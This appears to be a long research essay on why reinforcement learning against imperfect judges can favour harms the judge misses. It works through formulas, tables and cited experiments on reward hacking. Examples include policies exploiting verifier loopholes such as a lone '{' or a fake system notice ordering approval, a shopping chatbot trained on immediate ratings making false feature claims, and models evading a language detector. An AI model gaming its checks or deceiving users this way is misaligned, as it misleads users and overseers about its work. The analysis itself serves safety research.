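If $V$ and $X$ are independent and $V$ has the heavier tail, we can exchange their roles in Theorem 5, and a very high score then comes almost entirely from real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among top scores goes to 1 in this case when both follow power laws. Even when the error has the heavier power law, a heavy-tailed $V$ delays the decline. In their example, where the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, the decline begins only when selection reaches about the top one in four million.

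If the tails are equally heavy, a high score is equally likely to be almost all value or almost all error. Small differences between the tails then matter a great deal. If both follow power laws with tail index 3 and the error is twice as spread out, error produces eight of every nine extreme scores. The ninth has such high true utility that the average still grows, staying at about a sixth of the threshold. With tails that fall like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, which are heavy but thinner than any power law, the same doubling is enough for Theorem 5 to apply, and selection gains nothing in the limit.

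The reply to the reader acknowledged that anything could happen without assumptions about how error relates to utility. It gave two reasons to expect error to have the heavier tail. First, Goodhart's law is common in practice, and most metrics work only because people notice and fix them when they stop tracking the goal. Second, reinforcement learning systems that exploit a flaw in their reward often reach very high reward. The reply allowed for an exception if the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data. It also said that error won't be independent of utility, so the result depends mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are. The reader concluded that one can predict almost nothing without independence, which is correct as a statement about the theorems.

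The exchange leaves out which side of $V$ has the heavy tail. Only a heavy upper tail helps, because only outcomes of enormous real value can match the scores that enormous errors produce. Many actions have no such tail. Moving a database is worth about ten hours of staff time if it goes well, and no way of moving it is worth 50,000 hours, but losing the data can do that much damage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang briefly consider the case that missed harms produce, where the goal and the error have long tails but the measure does not. They suspect that the harm from optimizing then depends mostly on which side of the goal's distribution has the heavier tail. They call this discussion speculative because their theorems on heavy-tailed goals assume independence. Selection can favour a missed harm even without very large errors. In the database example, a threshold of 10.2 on the judge's score removes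 every run that makes a backup and keeps every run that skips it.

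## Why training can favour harms the judge misses

Training doesn't apply a threshold to the judge's score. It raises the probability of whatever scored well. The argument that this leads toward missed harms has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The judge misses some severe harms.
2. It misses them consistently, so the same kind of action gets an ordinary score every time.
3. Some of these actions score higher than the safe alternatives, for instance because they skip costly precautions.
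4. The policy takes these actions often enough for training to reward them.
5. Training therefore makes them more frequent.

This doesn't require the policy to have bad intentions or to know what the judge overlooks. Premise 4 matters because training can't reward an action that the policy never tries. The example below assumes that the policy starts with a small probability of taking the harmful action.

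### Three actions

Suppose the base policy takes a safe action 98.9% of the time. In 1% of cases it does a harm that the judge flags, and in 0.1% of cases it does a harm that the judge misses. The judge scores the safe action 0, the flagged harm −5 and the missed harm +0.5. Tilting the base policy exponentially by these rewards, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the effect of training with a KL penalty, gives:

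| $\beta$ | Flagged harm | Missed harm | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (base policy) | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | under 0.0001% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | under 0.0001% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.05 | under 0.0001% | 96% | 96% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, total harm has fallen by three quarters and flagged harm has practically disappeared, but missed harm has almost tripled and makes up nearly all the harm that remains. Anyone relying on the judge's flags would therefore conclude that the policy had become harmless. If a missed harm does more than about six times as much damage as a flagged one, the policy now does more damage on average than before training.

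As $\beta$ decreases and optimization gets stronger, total harm falls until $\beta$ is about 1.2, then rises, returning to the base policy's level at about 0.21. Below that, the optimized policy does more total harm than the base policy. The average score keeps rising throughout, from −0.05 for the base policy to 0.48 at $\beta = 0.05$.

The missed harm becomes more likely only because it scores an extra half point. If it scored 0, like the safe action, the formula would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and the missed harm would stay at 0.1% for every $\beta$. This would be true whether the harm used up 500 hours of staff time or 50 million. So heavy-tailed losses alone cause no drift. They affect how much damage a missed harm does, but training changes how often it happens only through the scores.

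Real training can break such a tie because it only approximates the formula. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself creates pressure toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Which of two equally rewarded outcomes would training favour?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, answer this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response. Their checker gives the same reward to correct responses ($G$) and to errors it wrongly accepts ($H$), and nothing to the responses it rejects ($N$). They model training as a smooth climb up the reward with no KL penalty. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which to change the network's weights so that the group becomes more likely,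 and let $q$ be the share of errors among accepted responses. This share grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$, so the more common errors already are, the more it adds to their growth. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses.

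With one response of each kind and a separate adjustable weight for each, the condition reduces to $q > 1/2$, so training favours the more common of the two accepted responses. That would protect the safe action in our example, which is 989 times more common than the missed harm. But a neural network changes many responses at once, and training can then favour errors that start with an equal or smaller share. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. The model started from demonstrations with equal numbers of correct responses and accepted errors. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint was presumably easier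 to learn than following the rules. Equal scores therefore remove the incentive to prefer the missed harm, but its share can still grow.

### The advantage a missed harm needs

Write $p_s$ and $p_m$ for the base probabilities of the safe action and the missed harm, and $a$ for the missed harm's *advantage*, meaning the extra score it gets over the safe action. In the ratio of their trained probabilities the constant $Z$ cancels:

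$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{missed})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})} = \frac{p_m}{p_s}\,e^{a/\beta}.$$

Any positive advantage increases this ratio. The missed harm becomes the more common of the two when the ratio passes 1, which happens when

$$a > \beta\,\ln\frac{p_s}{p_m} \approx \beta\,\ln\frac{1}{p_m}.$$

The approximation holds when the base policy takes the safe action with probability near 1. A policy that always takes the missed action is $\ln(1/p_m)$ nats from the base policy. Moving to it adds $a$ to the training objective and subtracts $\beta$ for each nat.

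In our example $\ln 989$ is 6.9, so the missed harm overtakes the safe action once $\beta$ drops below 0.072. Making the harm rarer to begin with helps little, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of its rarity. At a base probability of one in a million, the missed harm overtakes the safe action below a $\beta$ of 0.036, and at one in a billion, below 0.024. The same condition applies to a group of actions with the same advantage, if $p_m$ is their combined probability. A thousand obscure ways to skip a precaution, each a thousand times rarer than the single action in the example, have the same combined probability as that action.

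### Whether judges miss severe harms

A judge that reads an action and its immediate result is unlikely to notice damage elsewhere. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a database migration. The migration is valid and does what the user asked, but it silently drops a constraint (a rule that keeps records in different tables consistent) that other services depend on. Foreseeing this damage takes a forward model, which predicts an action's indirect effects before the action runs. According to the paper, language-model agents mostly lack one. A language model used as a judge may well lack one too.

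*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a judge on a simulated support desk with exact labels for all 400 runs. The method makes one step of a correct run faulty and checks whether the judge flags the result. Four types of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged, so a judge given only the request and the reply gets the same input for the faulty run as for the matching correct run. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only this input flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell them apart.

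When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. This limits the premise, since better information removed all of the judge's errors in this test. But longer records can also make a judge less accurate. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests judges on records of agents' work. Accuracy was fairly stable for records under 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The paper also reports that some judges had misplaced safety priorities and some lost track of constraints the user had updated.

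*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites several studies in which a successful outcome concealed an incorrect action. It also cites one in which physicians and language-model judges agreed less on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria concerning the text.

These results support premise 1 more strongly for faults in general than for disasters. They show that judges miss faults that leave no trace in the material they read, and a severe harm may leave no more trace than a mild one. For example, a single call erased PocketOS's data. The experiments above don't measure whether judges are more alert to commands known to be dangerous. If they are, their misses would become rarer as the harm gets more severe.

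### Consistent and random misses

A judge that catches 90% of harmful actions might have a 90% chance of catching each one, or it might always catch nine of ten equally common kinds and never catch the tenth. Training has very different effects in these two cases.

Let $d$ be the share of samples in which the judge catches a particular harmful action, and let $P$ be the amount by which the score then falls. On average the action scores $a - dP$ more than the safe one, so the incentive disappears when

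$$d\,P > a.$$

In the three-action example, $a$ is 0.5 and an action whose harm the judge notices scores −5, so $P$ is 5.5. The threshold is $0.5/5.5$, or about 9%, so catching the missed harm in a tenth of samples would be enough. If the judge catches it half the time, training at $\beta = 0.5$ reduces the harmful action's frequency from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. If the judge never catches it, $d$ is 0 and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

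False alarms weaken this protection. A judge that flags safe actions at a rate $f$ lowers their average score too, so the condition becomes $(d - f)P > a$. Mohammadi calls $d - f$, measured on matching pairs of runs, *paired discrimination*. The support-desk judge that saw only the reply had a $d$ of up to 76% but would still have removed none of the incentive, because its $f$ was just as high.

The rule also assumes that training uses the raw scores, but a common method called GRPO rescales them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes how GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven runs in a group of eight are safe and score 0. If the eighth commits the harm unnoticed and scores 0.5, its standardized score is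 +2.6. If the judge catches the harm and the run scores −5, its standardized score is −2.6, and a raw score of −5,000 would give the same result. In such a group, training discourages the harm only if the judge catches it more than half the time, however large the penalty. Variation among the other seven scores would change this threshold. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the simpler rule applies again.

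Luck also matters when the action is rare. If the judge catches one in ten occurrences, there is a 35% chance that it misses the first ten, and training then rewards the action at least ten times before first penalizing it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and consistent errors directly. They trained language models on sums with decimals, so that they always knew the right answer, and then corrupted the checker on purpose. One version accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Another accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on its first attempt after training:

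| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lower performance by a few points. They raise the average score of every wrong answer by the same amount, so a right answer still scores higher. The "python" rule destroyed the models' ability to solve sums, because they learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output. When Egashira and colleagues made this rule work only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it. This fits the average scores, because once a model can solve about nine sums in ten, solving them earns a higher score than a trick that works half the time.

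Random errors can be harmful. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on some questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% with none flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error affects the outcome more than how often the error occurs.

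Real judges' misses have to be consistent for harms outside their view, at least in the sense that matters here. The support-desk judge got the same input from a faulty run as from a correct one, so asking it again would have produced more flags without helping it tell the two apart. Adding other judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes, because their errors are correlated. As a rough guide, if every judge misses a harm half the time, nine independent judges all miss it once in 512 attempts, while two both miss it once in four.

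Developers can sometimes turn a consistent error into a random one. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents with a judge that compares two runs. In about 60% of comparisons, this judge preferred the run it read first. The training procedure shuffled the order, so the bias favoured neither run on average. This worked only because the developers knew about the bias and could vary its cause. They can't do the same when a judge misses a harm that nobody has thought of.

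### Why the harmful action can score higher

Premise 3 follows almost automatically from premise 1 whenever a precaution has a downside the judge can see. If the precaution lowers the score by $c$ and the judge forecasts a harm of $\hat h$ from skipping it, the careless action scores $c - \hat h$ more than the careful one. If the judge forecasts no harm, that advantage is the full $c$. The careless action can also score higher when the judge forecasts some of the harm. In the database example, skipping the backup wins whenever the forecast harm is less than half an hour.

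Some judges are designed to favour completing the task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the developers instruct the judge to penalize refusals of harmless requests and to prefer helpful completion to refusal in borderline cases, so that the agent doesn't refuse too much. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes a trade-off for agents that use software tools, in which conservative behaviour is potentially safer but less helpful than aggressive task completion. In a borderline case the judge isn't sure there is any harm, so a rule that prefers completion in such cases favours actions whose harms are hard to see.

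Not every harm a judge misses gives the agent an advantage. The migration that drops a constraint saves the agent nothing, so it has no obvious advantage over a correct one. A judge can also favour a precaution without foreseeing what it prevents, for example if its instructions give credit for backups. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports that some judges seem to have learned to treat more tool use as more helpful. The paper treats this as a weakness, since an agent could pad its work with irrelevant calls, but such a judge might well prefer the run with the extra backup step. The drift argument is therefore strongest for harms that come from skipping a burdensome step, when the judge can easily see the burden but not the benefit.

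### Foresight and hindsight

Flattering advice can also gain an advantage, because it raises a rating at once and does its harm later. Liang and colleagues measured how large the gap between rating and outcome becomes. People who rate a chatbot straight after a conversation have to predict how its advice will turn out, and the value under this prediction is called *foresight* value. The prediction rests partly on what the chatbot told them, so the chatbot can improve its rating by making them too optimistic. *Hindsight* value instead depends on an outcome, which a world model (here, a language model that predicts what happens next) can simulate without reading the chatbot's claims. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) trains on hindsight ratings.

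In the main experiment, the chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. It is given the price and eight features of each product, with some features listed as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and may also want the lowest price. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

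Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes, and it supplied 10,000 training comparisons between conversations. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns whether the purchased product has the required feature before giving a rating. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer gets the full information. Liang and colleagues used two training methods. PPO scores new responses with a reward model as training goes on, whereas DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. For Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the averages were:

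| Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, the ratings were nearly perfect, but the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for instance that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Hindsight feedback lowered the ratings and brought true utility above zero. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B gave advice about restaurants and online courses.

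The effect held with real people. Two hundred participants each went through one shopping scenario with a version of Llama-3-8B trained either on immediate feedback or on hindsight. At first, satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 in the immediate-feedback group and 3.69 in the hindsight group. After participants learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the immediate-feedback group but barely changed in the hindsight group, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 in the immediate-feedback group and 0.43 in the hindsight group. In the immediate-feedback group, 64% of participants regretted their choice, compared with 23% in the hindsight group.

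This is good evidence that a judge's ordinary blind spots can give harmful outputs a large advantage, and that simulated outcomes can remove much of it. But the experiments contain no catastrophes, because true utility never falls below −1.

### Manipulation and selection

Liang and colleagues also argue more generally that even if the world model is inaccurate, its inaccuracies don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. The table gives this some support. Llama-2-7B is a less accurate simulator than the 70-billion-parameter model, but using it lowered true utility by only 0.06 points.

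The claim is right about *manipulation*, which means changing the judge's forecast for a given outcome by changing what the judge hears. A simulator that never reads the sales pitch can't believe it. (The separation isn't perfect in the experiments, because the evaluator who gives the final rating sees the simulated outcome and also remembers the conversation.)

Even if the policy can't alter the simulator, training can select for actions the simulator misjudges, because the policy chooses the actions and the simulator may be more accurate about some than others. Suppose a world model simulates database moves without reading anything the coding agent writes about them, and the moves always succeed in its simulations. Skipping the backup still scores half a point more than making one, so training favours skipping. To rule this out, the simulator's average error would have to be the same for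 every action the policy might take, which is a much stronger condition than independence from the policy's words.

Liang and colleagues report a failure that looks like training selecting for a harm the judge misses. A customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Product A has them and costs 950 dollars, product B has them and costs 770, and product C costs 584 but its listing doesn't specify the racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommends A as the only suitable product and doesn't mention B or C. The customer buys A, and the simulated outcome shows that its racks are adjustable. But partial hindsight leaves out the products the customer didn't buy, so the rating doesn't reflect the 180 dollars wasted. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had made a false claim about a feature, whereas this one caused a harm that the simulated outcome left out. The harm is small,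 with a true utility of 0.81 instead of 1. A single conversation can't show that training caused the omission, but Liang and colleagues attribute the risk to the missing observations.

Their theory deals with a different omission, namely harm that arrives after the simulation has stopped. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, later rewards count less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the reward at each step lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, then stopping early changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

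$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, bringing this below 0.1 takes about 50 steps if rewards span 2 points and about 150 if they span 100,000. Late harms are therefore manageable even when they are large, provided the rewards have known limits. The formula guarantees nothing if rewards are unbounded. It also assumes that the simulated steps are correct, so it doesn't account for harms that the simulator would never produce, however long it ran.

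### Whether penalties teach general caution

The three-action formula treats every action separately, but a network that learns to avoid flagged harms might become more careful in general, which would also reduce missed harms. In the example, the flagged harm scores 5 points below the safe action and the missed harm scores half a point above it, so the missed harm would lose its advantage if a tenth of the flagged harm's penalty carried over to it. This is only a rough indication, because networks do not generalize by adding and subtracting points.

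In some cases, what a model learns in one setting carries over to others. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B models only on shopping conversations, then tested their general trustworthiness. After hindsight training, average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model, and the model refused to give out private email addresses in 71% of cases, up from 62%. After training on immediate feedback, the figures were 0.43 and 58%. Honesty learned in shopping conversations seems to have spread to other topics, but so did the bad habits learned from immediate feedback. If training rewards a model for skipping one precaution, the model could become careless about others too.

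In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya and colleagues had some accepted answers checked for real correctness during training and used the results to steer the model away from errors. The model got 97.2% of the test problems right when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when one in four was, so penalizing a quarter of the errors removed nearly all of them. Each accepted answer had the same chance of an audit, and the errors all exploited the same gap in the checker. This is therefore a random miss with a catch rate of 25%, which the rule $dP > a$ already covers. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a kind of error that the audits never catch.

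One experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models avoided the penalty without improving more broadly. The comparison with caution is loose, because answering in English isn't dangerous. Still, the experiment shows that a model's response to a penalty can be very narrow.

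Two features of training also work against general caution. A judge that penalizes needless refusals, like the one in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, penalizes caution whenever it detects no danger, including when it has missed a harm. The penalties for flagged harms also stop once the policy has learned to avoid them. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy in our example commits a flagged harm only about once in two million actions, so penalties almost never reinforce any general caution, while the missed harm earns its half point every time. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would penalize some kinds of harm during training and then count harms of the kinds the judge can't detect.

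## Which of a judge's errors a trained policy finds

Training can reward an action only after the policy has taken it, so a judge can have a serious flaw that never affects training. Testing the judge by itself doesn't show which flaws will matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a small judge accepted many worthless answers when researchers fed them to it directly, but the policy trained against that judge never exploited the weakness. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model into a more accurate judge, the policy trained against the new judge did exploit it. The fourth premise of the drift argument, that the policy takes a harmful action often enough for training to reward it, therefore depends on the policy and the judge together.

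### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from two measurements that they take before training. One is the *propensity*, $\hat p$, which is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of worthless answer. The other is the judge's *false-positive rate*, or FPR, which is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that answer as correct. Multiplying them gives the *exposure*:

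$$\text{exposure} = \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

If the policy answers with a lone "{" 2% of the time and the judge accepts "{" on 60% of problems, the exposure is 1.2%. In a training step with 256 responses, the judge would wrongly reward about three.

The policy in the experiment was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model given mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven other models, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, served as judges. Each accepted or rejected the policy's answer after comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers measured the accuracy of six judges, which were right about 93% to 99% of the time on the policy's ordinary answers. But all but one of the seven also accepted some answers that contained no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns, including "{", random characters, a fake system notice ordering approval, a bare claim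 that the answer is correct, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

The policy almost never produces these patterns on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fitting any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the policy to produce them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers with examples of each pattern. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern had each percentage once and the policy's tendency to produce a pattern did not depend on how readily the judges accept it.

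The 36 main runs used GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that followed it and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

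| Ranking before training | Runs where the top-ranked pattern was exploited first |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the twelve runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

The false-positive rate is more useful than the table suggests for identifying which patterns are at risk at all. On a measure where 1 means perfect separation of exploited from unexploited patterns and 0.5 means guessing, it reached 0.937 in the 24 runs with the main four judges, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The twelve successes also come from only three starting policies, but six further runs each started from a policy of their own. Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns in each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that the one with higher exposure was weaker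 on one of the factors. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with higher exposure came first all six times.

Exposure also explains how the more accurate judge could be worse to train against. That judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on 13%. With the same starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other judge in one.

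A pattern with twice the exposure took over in about half the time. Each exploited pattern in the main runs had appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded responses before it took over, and no pattern in those runs took over if it started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. But in three of the six further runs, a second pattern that had started at 0.89 to 1.46 replaced the first by step 300. All three runs with planted patterns that were matched to controls showed exploitation, while the three control runs without planted patterns showed none. In a separate check, an unseeded policy produced 5 pattern responses in 76,800 samples.

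All these patterns are overrated actions in the sense used here, because a "{" earns full marks but is worth nothing. None of them is harmful, but the relation between exposure and reward should still apply to harms the judge misses, because GRPO uses only the scores. The count of 234 to 804 comes from one small policy and one set of training settings, and it may be quite different elsewhere.

### After the first loophole

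Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which it exploits later. In six runs a second pattern then became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early in a run, a pattern has to outscore the policy's ordinary answers. Once one pattern fills most of each group, another has to outscore that pattern, which it can do only if the judge accepts it more reliably. Early training therefore favours patterns that the policy produces often, while later training favours those that the judge accepts most reliably, provided the policy still produces them. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's output, and the first pattern remained dominant.

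Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after noticing a problem. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over before. A different pattern then took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

This result is discouraging for anyone who plans to fix a judge one flaw at a time, and harmful actions that the judge misses make the problem worse. A policy that answers every question with "{" attracts attention and can't do anything else, harmful or useful. Once a developer blocks that trick, further training leads the policy to exploit the judge's remaining errors. A harmful action that the judge misses looks like ordinary work, so nobody is likely to write a rule against it.

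### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues divided the problems by difficulty. The untrained policy solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy problem five to seven times. During training, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The main judges accepted the patterns 14.7% of the time on both hard and easy problems, so the difference must come from how the rewards affected training.

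GRPO turns each response's score into a standardized one, the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training pushes that response's probability up or down. If the judge gives only 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted response has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}.$$

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
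| 5 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

On a hard problem, an accepted "{" may be the only accepted response, in which case it gets the full advantage of 2.47. (The earlier GRPO example gives 2.6 because it divides by a slightly different version of the standard deviation.) On an easy problem, several correct solutions are accepted too, so the "{" gets a smaller advantage. In the first ten steps, an accepted response on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would reduce this ratio to about two but not eliminate the effect.

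Difficulty also sets the acceptance rate that a trick must beat, because a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's typical response. The judges that the policy exploited accepted about 20% of early responses on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. A trick that works half the time would therefore gain on average on hard problems but lose on easy ones. In one of the repeated runs, the researchers had expected the fake system notice to become dominant. It had high exposure, but the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the average response, and it did not spread.

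For a coding agent with an accept-or-reject judge, this suggests that missed harms spread mainly on tasks where careful attempts often fail. If every careful database move passes, a careless one that skips the backup and also passes earns no advantage. But if careful moves often run out of time and careless ones finish, training strongly favors skipping the backup. When the judge gives graded scores, missed harms can also spread on easy tasks. As in the earlier GRPO example, one careless run that scores half a point more than seven careful ones gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

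*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence for agents that use software tools. The agents exploited flaws more often as tasks became harder and involved longer chains of steps, and models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder variants. The benchmark tests finished models, so its results can't show whether group-normalized advantages caused the pattern.

### The arithmetic of rare actions

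Extrapolating from these runs to much rarer actions is speculative. The table assumes that the judge never catches a certain harmful action, that training needs 234 rewarded examples of it (the smallest number in the main runs), and that the policy keeps taking the action at its starting rate.

| Starting rate | Occurrences in 76,800 samples | Samples needed for 234 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,840 | 4,680 |
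| 0.1% | 77 | 234,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 23 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 234 million |

A one-in-a-million action would most likely never appear in a run the size of Lyu and colleagues'. Collecting 234 such actions would take about 3,000 runs of that size.

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training would end up, and it depends only on the logarithm of rarity. But the time training takes to begin moving there, shown in the table, grows in direct proportion to rarity. The optimal policy can therefore almost always choose a harm that the judge misses, even when that harm would not appear in any run a developer could afford.

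The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. An action's rate rises as training reinforces it, and the exploited patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs were rewarded at up to 4.5 times their starting rate. Applying that factor would reduce the estimate from 234 million samples to about 52 million. A one-in-a-million action also has an exposure at least 7,500 times lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited in those runs, and nobody has tested whether their timing rule holds at such low exposure.

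The rarity of the action matters here, not the rarity of the disaster. In the database example, skipping the backup leads to a disaster once in a hundred times, but the base policy skips it 5% of the time. At that rate, a run with 256 samples per step would contain 234 occurrences within 19 steps. This can happen without any database being lost, because the judge scores forecasts. Rarity therefore protects against actions the policy hardly ever tries, but gives almost no protection against ordinary carelessness.

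Carelessness may even be especially easy for a policy to find, because careless actions usually succeed. A move made without a backup, for example, succeeds 99 times in a hundred. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in judges that grade against a list of criteria. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias. The more closely the biased feature correlated with genuine success early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it.

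### Growth without sampling

An action can also become more common before the policy has ever tried it, because the same network weights produce every action. Moya and colleagues' growth condition, given earlier for a checker that rewards correct responses and accepted errors alike, separates this effect from that of the errors' own rewards. One part, which they call *hack bias*, grows with the errors' share and is practically zero for an error the policy almost never makes. The other part, *leakage*, doesn't depend on that share and can be positive even for such an error.

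For example, suppose an agent's slow, thorough attempts tend to time out and the judge rejects them, while faster attempts pass. Training then makes the agent work faster, and the fastest way to move a database is without a backup. The agent could drift toward skipping the backup even if it had not yet done so in any sampled run.

Moya and colleagues also work out when this growth starts to cost real performance. Let $p$ be the share of all responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of errors among them, so that correct responses make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. Training raises the reward while lowering correctness exactly when, at some moment,

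$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which correct responses decline as errors make up more of the accepted responses. The right side is the rate at which correct responses increase because the checker accepts more overall. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while errors go from 20% to 40% of accepted responses, correct responses fall from 40% to 36% of the total, even though the average reward rises.

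In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on how common accepted errors were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness kept improving. At 50%, it declined throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, so checking real performance only early in that run would have missed the decline.

The analysis assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, so every possible response contributes, however improbable. In real training, a response that is never sampled contributes no reward of its own. The condition therefore determines whether an error *tends* to grow from a given starting point. For a rare error with no positive leakage, how rarely it is sampled still limits how soon growth can begin.

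### Errors that spread to new cases

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured which judge errors carry over to questions not seen in training. In 814 runs, they trained two language models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Training used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2.

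When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that question alone. On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

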